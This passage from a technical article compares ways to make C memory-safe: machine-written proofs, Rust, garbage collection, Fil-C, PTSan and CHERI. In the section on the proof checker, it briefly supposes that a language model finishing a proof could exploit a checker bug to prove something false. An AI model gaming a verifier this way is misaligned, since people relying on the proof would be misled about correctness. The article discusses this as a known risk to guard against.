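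Where Claude patched the code, the theorem applies only to the patched version, so users of the library have no guarantee until its maintainers accept the patch. The patch must also preserve what the library does, which the theorem does not ensure. For example, a parser that rejected every file would satisfy the theorem because it would exit normally on every input.

This is a risk with patches written by language models. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious vulnerabilities in a range of simulated settings. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, and sometimes subtly changed how the program behaved. A proof would expose an incomplete fix if the fuzz test could reach the remaining path, but it would not detect a change in behaviour. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is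 publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, which are the easiest for outsiders to assess. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the 239 entry points are only the successful attempts.

Besides proving the absence of crashes, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. This theorem rules out a function that avoids crashes by rejecting every file.

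### Copying CPython into a proof language

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) uses proofs differently, applying them to a Lean copy of CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote CPython's functions line by line in Lean, then tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then had to accept the work.

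One C function calculates how many numbers a range contains, using unsigned arithmetic that wraps around at 2^64. Lean's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a Lean copy that used them would behave correctly where the C might overflow, and the proof would miss the bug. The agents therefore wrote operations that wrap around as C's do.

By 9 November the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, and 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Andrews and Zhang mention that such bugs occur in unusual cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. The growable array failed in the same way.

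However, these proofs do not establish that CPython is memory-safe. They apply to the Lean copies, and only tests check that the copies match the C code. The copies also leave out memory bookkeeping, where mistakes in C programs often lead to use-after-free bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that proof work done entirely by language models is excellent at finding bugs, because writing a formal description requires stating every assumption, but does not yet establish whether the code is correct.

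Proof work can also find bugs that model review misses. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in the Monad blockchain that were found during proof work after Claude Opus 4.8 had missed them.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem states what the programmer intended. For example, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. Such gaps are common even in specifications that experts publish as models for others. A later review of one benchmark for verified programming judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably erroneous.

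Memory safety is less exposed to this problem than most properties, because its definition is the same for every program and experts need to write it only once. But a proof about a single C function also needs a precondition. If the precondition contradicts itself, every statement about the function becomes provable, and the proof is worthless. An example is requiring a length to be both above ten and below five, though real contradictions are harder to see. Proving a whole program removes most of this danger, because each caller must establish the preconditions of the functions it calls, and a contradictory one would block the proof. The October theorems have this advantage, and a reader needs to trust only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

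Tests can check the specification that a proof relies on, even though they cannot prove the program correct. Anthropic's researchers also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. According to OpenNET, they then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The comparison was needed because the proof shows only that the interpreter follows the description, which could itself be wrong.

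*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Older projects such as seL4 earned trust partly because other experts spent years examining their definitions and building on them, and bugs still turned up. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand. The number of experts who can judge the definitions has not grown to match.

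### Faults beneath the proof

Even a well-chosen theorem depends on a trusted base. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib written and proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. It also crashed the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

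Neither fault contradicts the proof, which was about the compression code, but the distinction would not matter to an attacker. Verified programs are still worth fuzzing because a fuzzer runs the real program with everything underneath it, so it can reach faults in parts that the proof assumed to be correct.

The proof checker is part of the trusted base too. A language model trying to finish a proof could find a bug in the checker, by accident or by searching, and use it to prove something false. The same concern applies to holes in the Rust compiler. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them.

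### How such proofs compare with Rust

The table shows what has to be correct for each kind of memory-safety guarantee to hold:

| Must be correct | Safe Rust | Proof about C source | Proof about a compiled C program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Rust compiler's safety checks | Yes | No | No |
| The compiler's translation into machine code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Library code without a proof | Only its unsafe parts | Yes | No, if the proof includes the library |
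| The theorem for this program | No | Yes | Yes |
| The proof checker | No | Yes | Yes |
| A formal description of the language or processor | No | Yes, of C | Yes, of the processor |

A proof about a compiled program relies on fewer large pieces of software. Keles still considers the proof's trusted base huge, because it includes descriptions of the processor and Linux. Many more users have looked for mistakes in the Rust compiler than in either description.

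Rust and proved C differ more in the work each change requires. The Rust compiler repeats its checks at every build, but after an edit to proved C, somebody has to repair the proof. If the proof is about the compiled program, a new compiler version may also require a repair, even when the source hasn't changed. One Rocq proof for the Monad blockchain took four person-weeks, according to category.xyz. Language models may make repairs much easier, since they wrote 180 million lines in a few weeks, but those figures are for first proofs. A project with dozens of changes a day would have to keep repairing its proof or accept that it covers an older version.

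A C compiler does not check that calls meet a function's preconditions, whereas the Rust compiler checks calls against the function's signature. Even if a team proved a C library correct and published its preconditions, an application could still pass the library a freed pointer unless the application was also proved to meet them.

Safe Rust also excludes data races in every program, while the October proofs cover only one thread. A 2026 proof about xv6, a teaching operating system written in C and assembly, does cover eight processors running at once, along with interrupts and power cuts. But that proof applies to one small kernel and required a formal description of each device.

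Safe Rust can still panic, but the October theorems for C exclude crashes as well as memory errors. Under their assumptions, no input to the entry points they cover can crash the program. The proofs also let a project keep C code that has worked for decades, whereas a rewrite may introduce new mistakes, as Bun's did with 19 regressions.

This is a good reason to prove things about old C but a weaker reason to write new C, because proofs about Rust are easier. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains how the company translates Rust functions into Lean. The borrow checker has already ruled out harmful aliasing, so the translation can treat each function as a mathematical one, with no claims about who owns which memory. The company writes, "We do not prove memory safety. Rust already did that," and concentrates on proving that the program does what it should.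 For example, Claude wrote a Python interpreter in Rust and verified it with Verus, a proof tool for Rust.

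## Memory safety enforced while the program runs

A borrow checker or a proof rules out memory errors before a program runs. A language can also check each memory access as it happens and stop the program before an invalid one. Rust does this for array indexes. Checking every pointer access is harder because the check must also determine whether the memory behind the pointer is still in use.

### Garbage-collected languages

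Most programmers already rely on run-time enforcement because they write in languages such as Java, Python, JavaScript and Go. These languages have no `free`. Instead, a garbage collector starts from the program's global variables and the local variables of running functions, follows every pointer, and releases only the objects it cannot reach. Use-after-free and double free therefore cannot happen in ordinary code. Bounds checks stop out-of-range array accesses, and programs cannot do arithmetic on ordinary pointers.

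The growable-array bug is harmless in Go. Appending to a full array copies the numbers to a larger block, but the old block stays in memory as long as `first` points to it, so the program prints the right number. If the program later changed the array's first element, `first` would still point to the old value, which would be a logic error.

Garbage collection uses extra memory and processor time. With default settings, Go's collector waits until the heap has roughly doubled since the last collection, so a program may occupy about twice the memory it needs. The collector then does most of its work while the program runs. This overhead is acceptable for most software but not for a kernel or an audio driver. *Defining the memory safe problem* therefore treats the choice of language as hard only for systems software that needs control over memory and cannot have a collector. For anything else,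 a developer can ask a model for Go or Java instead of choosing between C and Rust.

Go's memory safety has one gap because the language allows data races. Its growable array, the slice, stores an address and a length side by side. As with the vector earlier, a racing thread can get one slice's address with another's length and read out of bounds. Java avoids this because it stores an array's length with the array itself, so a racing thread gets one valid array or the other. *Defining the memory safe problem* still does not count Go as an unsafe language, because such races rarely lead to vulnerabilities in practice.

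### How Fil-C checks a pointer

Fil-C is a compiler that brings this kind of enforcement to existing C and C++. Filip Pizlo, who previously worked on the systems that run Java and JavaScript programs, began it in 2023. It gives every pointer two parts: the address, which the program can see and change, and a hidden capability, which records the lower and upper bounds of the block the pointer came from. Pizlo calls these invisible capabilities InvisiCaps. According to Fil-C's *Garbage In, Memory Safety Out!*, a program may access N bytes at address `a` only if:

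- `a` is at or above the lower bound,
- `a` is below the upper bound, and
- `a + N` does not go past the upper bound.

Any other access stops the program. Here is an out-of-bounds write from Fil-C's *InvisiCaps By Example*:

```c
char *x = malloc(100);
char *y = malloc(100);
x[y - x] = '!';
```

1. Each call to `malloc` returns a pointer with a capability for its own block.
2. `y - x` is the distance between the blocks, so `x[y - x]` has the same address as the first byte of `y`. The arithmetic changes the address but keeps the capability of `x`.
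3. Before the write, the program compares that address with the bounds of `x`. The address is outside them, so the program panics and prints the line responsible.

AddressSanitizer does not report this write because the block at `y` is live. Attackers can exploit errors like this. In *PTSan*, Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon (2026) exploited a critical flaw in the image library ImageMagick that let an attacker choose how far past a buffer to write. They aimed the write at another live object, and AddressSanitizer did not report it.

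A use-after-free goes as follows:

1. The program calls `free(p)`. Fil-C keeps the memory for now and sets the upper bound equal to the lower bound.
2. Every copy of `p` shares the same capability, so all the copies lose access at once.
3. A later access through any of them fails the bounds check, and the program panics.
4. The garbage collector makes the block available again only when no pointer could use it to reach a new object.

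The last step lets Fil-C catch accesses to a freed block that AddressSanitizer can miss once the memory has been reused. In one of Fil-C's examples, the program frees a block, makes 100 million further allocations and still panics when it writes through the old pointer.

This protection could fail if a program could overwrite a capability. Fil-C therefore keeps the capabilities of stored pointers in separate memory that none of the program's pointers are allowed to access. If the program overwrites a stored pointer with an arbitrary number, the address changes but the capability does not, and the program normally panics the next time it uses that pointer to access memory.

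Fil-C is more precise than the borrow checker. It runs the growable-array program correctly when the array has room to spare and stops the program when `push` has moved the array, whereas Rust rejects the program at compile time in both cases. Fil-C also accepts a doubly linked list without a workaround.

### Speed, memory and recompiling everything

An early version of Fil-C ran programs 200 times slower than normal C, and a later one about ten times slower. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* puts the current slowdown at about four times "in the bad cases". *Fil-C*, a forum thread about a 2026 talk by Pizlo, reports worse figures, with Pizlo measuring a median slowdown of four times and Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, measuring six. A Fil-C build of SQLite would have stopped the write to index −2 that Big Sleep found, but few SQLite users would accept a database six times slower.

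Some programs hardly slow down when compiled with Fil-C. Alden (2025), in *Fil-C*, compiled the command shell Bash this way and noticed no difference, though Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Structures that contain pointers take up twice as much memory, because Fil-C must also store the pointers' capabilities.

Fil-C is highly compatible with C source code. CPython, OpenSSH and Emacs need few or no changes, and Pizlo has built a complete set of Linux user programs with it. But Fil-C passes capabilities along with function arguments, so its output cannot link with libraries built by other compilers, and developers must rebuild every library a program uses. When Alden wrote, it also could not link with Rust. The kernel and part of Fil-C's own runtime remain ordinary C, and they belong to the trusted base along with the compiler and the garbage collector.

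Other ways to protect C add less overhead or prevent fewer errors. Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala (2026), in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation*, combined several of them, including memory allocators that delay reuse and an extension of C with checked pointers. Rust was faster on seven of nine benchmarks, where the protected C was 1.5 to 4.5 times slower. One combination crashed immediately because the two tools handled memory in conflicting ways.

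PTSan, the tool that Davis and colleagues built, comes closer to Fil-C's protection with less overhead. It stores a 16-bit object number in the unused top bits of each pointer and looks up the object's bounds in a table. It added 57% to the running time of a standard benchmark suite and almost nothing to memory use. Sixteen bits allow only about 65,000 live objects at a time, although 91% of the 167 programs in another test collection stayed within that limit. PTSan also reuses the numbers, so a pointer to a freed object passes the check if a new object at the same address gets the same number.

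### Errors inside one allocation

Fil-C gives each block one pair of bounds, so it does not detect an overrun that stays within the block. It would let the earlier `set_char` function write past `name` into `is_admin`. A short program in the forum thread *Purely Technical Discussion* contains a similar overrun, and Fil-C does not report it. Rust would panic, because its bounds check applies to the array itself.

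The limitation matters more in programs that manage their own memory. Many C programs request one large block and divide it among hundreds of small objects. Fil-C treats the block as a single object, so a program can overrun one of the small objects, or use it after releasing it, without a panic.

Data races have different effects in Fil-C than in Go or Rust. Two threads that write the same pointer variable can leave it with the address of one pointer and the capability of the other. Fil-C then stops the program on the next access, because the address lies outside the capability's bounds. In Pizlo's test program, this happened in about 1% of runs. The race can still corrupt the program's data, but it cannot give the program access to memory it has no right to use.

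The table compares what happens to each error when the Rust is safe code and the Go is ordinary code:

| Error | Rust | Go | Fil-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index outside an array | Panic | Panic | Panic if the access leaves the allocation |
| Use-after-free | Compiler rejects it | Cannot occur | Panic |
| Data race | Compiler rejects it | Compiles, and can break memory safety | Compiles, but cannot break memory safety |

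### Help from the processor

Hardware can greatly reduce the overhead of such checks. In memory tagging, the processor gives each small piece of memory a number and puts the same number in the pointers meant to reach it. An access with the wrong number fails. Arm's version uses 4-bit numbers, so a bad pointer has a one in 16 chance of matching if the numbers are random. A related software tool, HWASAN, uses 8 bits and misses one bad access in 256. These detection rates are excellent for finding bugs but give weaker protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker needs 11 attempts for a better than even chance of success when the odds are one in 16, and about 178 when they are one in 256. Each failure crashes the program, so the defenders may notice the attack before it succeeds.

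CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge and the research institute SRI, implements capabilities in hardware. Its pointers are 128 bits long and include their bounds, and programs cannot forge them. To prevent use-after-free as well, the system does not reuse freed memory until it has found and disabled old pointers to it. *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) reduced the average slowdown caused by this protection from 4.3% to 0.7%, and *PICASSO* (2026) reduced the extra memory use from 34% to 8%. These overheads are small, but few computers have CHERI processors, and C programs that assume 64-bit pointers need changes.

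### Zig's planned mode and the quarrel over Rust

In July 2026 Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, proposed to "introduce an actually memory safe (unlike Rust) compilation mode inspired by Fil-C". The forum thread *New Proposal by Andrew* explains that the existing modes would remain and that programmers could choose the new one when safety matters more than speed. Kelley estimated that programs would take between one and six times as long to run. C libraries built the same way could link with the Zig code, so the checks would cover the whole program. Commenters pointed out that Zig programs routinely supply their own memory allocators, which would have to support the checks for them to apply to individual objects.

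The phrase "unlike Rust" caused an argument. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) reports that Pizlo also calls Rust memory-unsafe because `unsafe` can bypass its checks. The criticism has some merit. Fil-C has no `unsafe` statement, and its checks cover all the libraries in a program built with it. A Rust program such as Bun contains thousands of unsafe blocks and calls large C libraries that the borrow checker does not check.

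Sarnacki answers by citing Android's record with Rust, and adds that programs which need `unsafe` often could not accept a garbage collector anyway. Sarnacki asks whether it is better to prevent 99.9% of issues in every program or all of them in 90% of programs. The figures are invented, but they describe the choice fairly. Fil-C also turns errors into crashes, many of which Rust would have reported before release. This difference applies to use-after-free and data races, but not to bad array indexes, which both languages stop only when they happen.

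The disagreement is partly about what memory safety means. Posting as pizlonator, Pizlo defines a program as memory-safe if each pointer reaches only what its capability allows. A commenter called mirashii replied that this permits corruption inside a single buffer, which is common in code that reads network packets or files. Safe Rust is stricter than Fil-C if the definition counts each array separately, but Fil-C protects more of the program if it counts whole allocations. Van Cutsem (2025) calls the comparison "apples and oranges" because Fil-C is meant to protect existing C code. The two could also work together. Pizlo said in the 2026 talk that Fil-C's method should work for any language that uses LLVM, the compiler framework Rust uses.

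### Model-written C that stops instead

Fil-C strengthens the case for model-written C because it guarantees that every execution is memory-safe, except for errors within a single allocation, even if the code contains memory errors. Tests cannot guarantee this. However, the program may stop while in service. At the low estimate of the error rate in Android's C, a million lines would contain about 110 memory errors, and Fil-C would turn most of them into places where certain inputs stop the program.

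Ordinary use may seldom trigger memory errors. According to the forum thread on Pizlo's talk, someone asked how many had turned up in the Linux programs Pizlo runs with Fil-C, and the answer was none. Those programs have been in use for years, unlike new model-written code. A Fil-C panic also ends the whole process, whereas a Rust panic by default ends only one thread, so a Rust server can often drop one request and keep answering the others.

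Fil-C could also be useful during development. Its panic message includes the source line and the pointer's bounds, so an agent has a specific error to fix. Fil-C also catches overruns into live objects that AddressSanitizer misses. But the agent gets the panic message only if a test triggers the error.

The case for Fil-C is weaker for a new program than for an old one. Fil-C requires a garbage collector, and a team that can accept one could have a model write Go instead, which has no `free` to misuse. Fil-C makes most sense where models extend a large C program that nobody wants to rewrite and that would still be acceptable if it ran several times slower. Even there, an attacker who finds an input that causes a panic can stop the service again after every restart until someone fixes the error.
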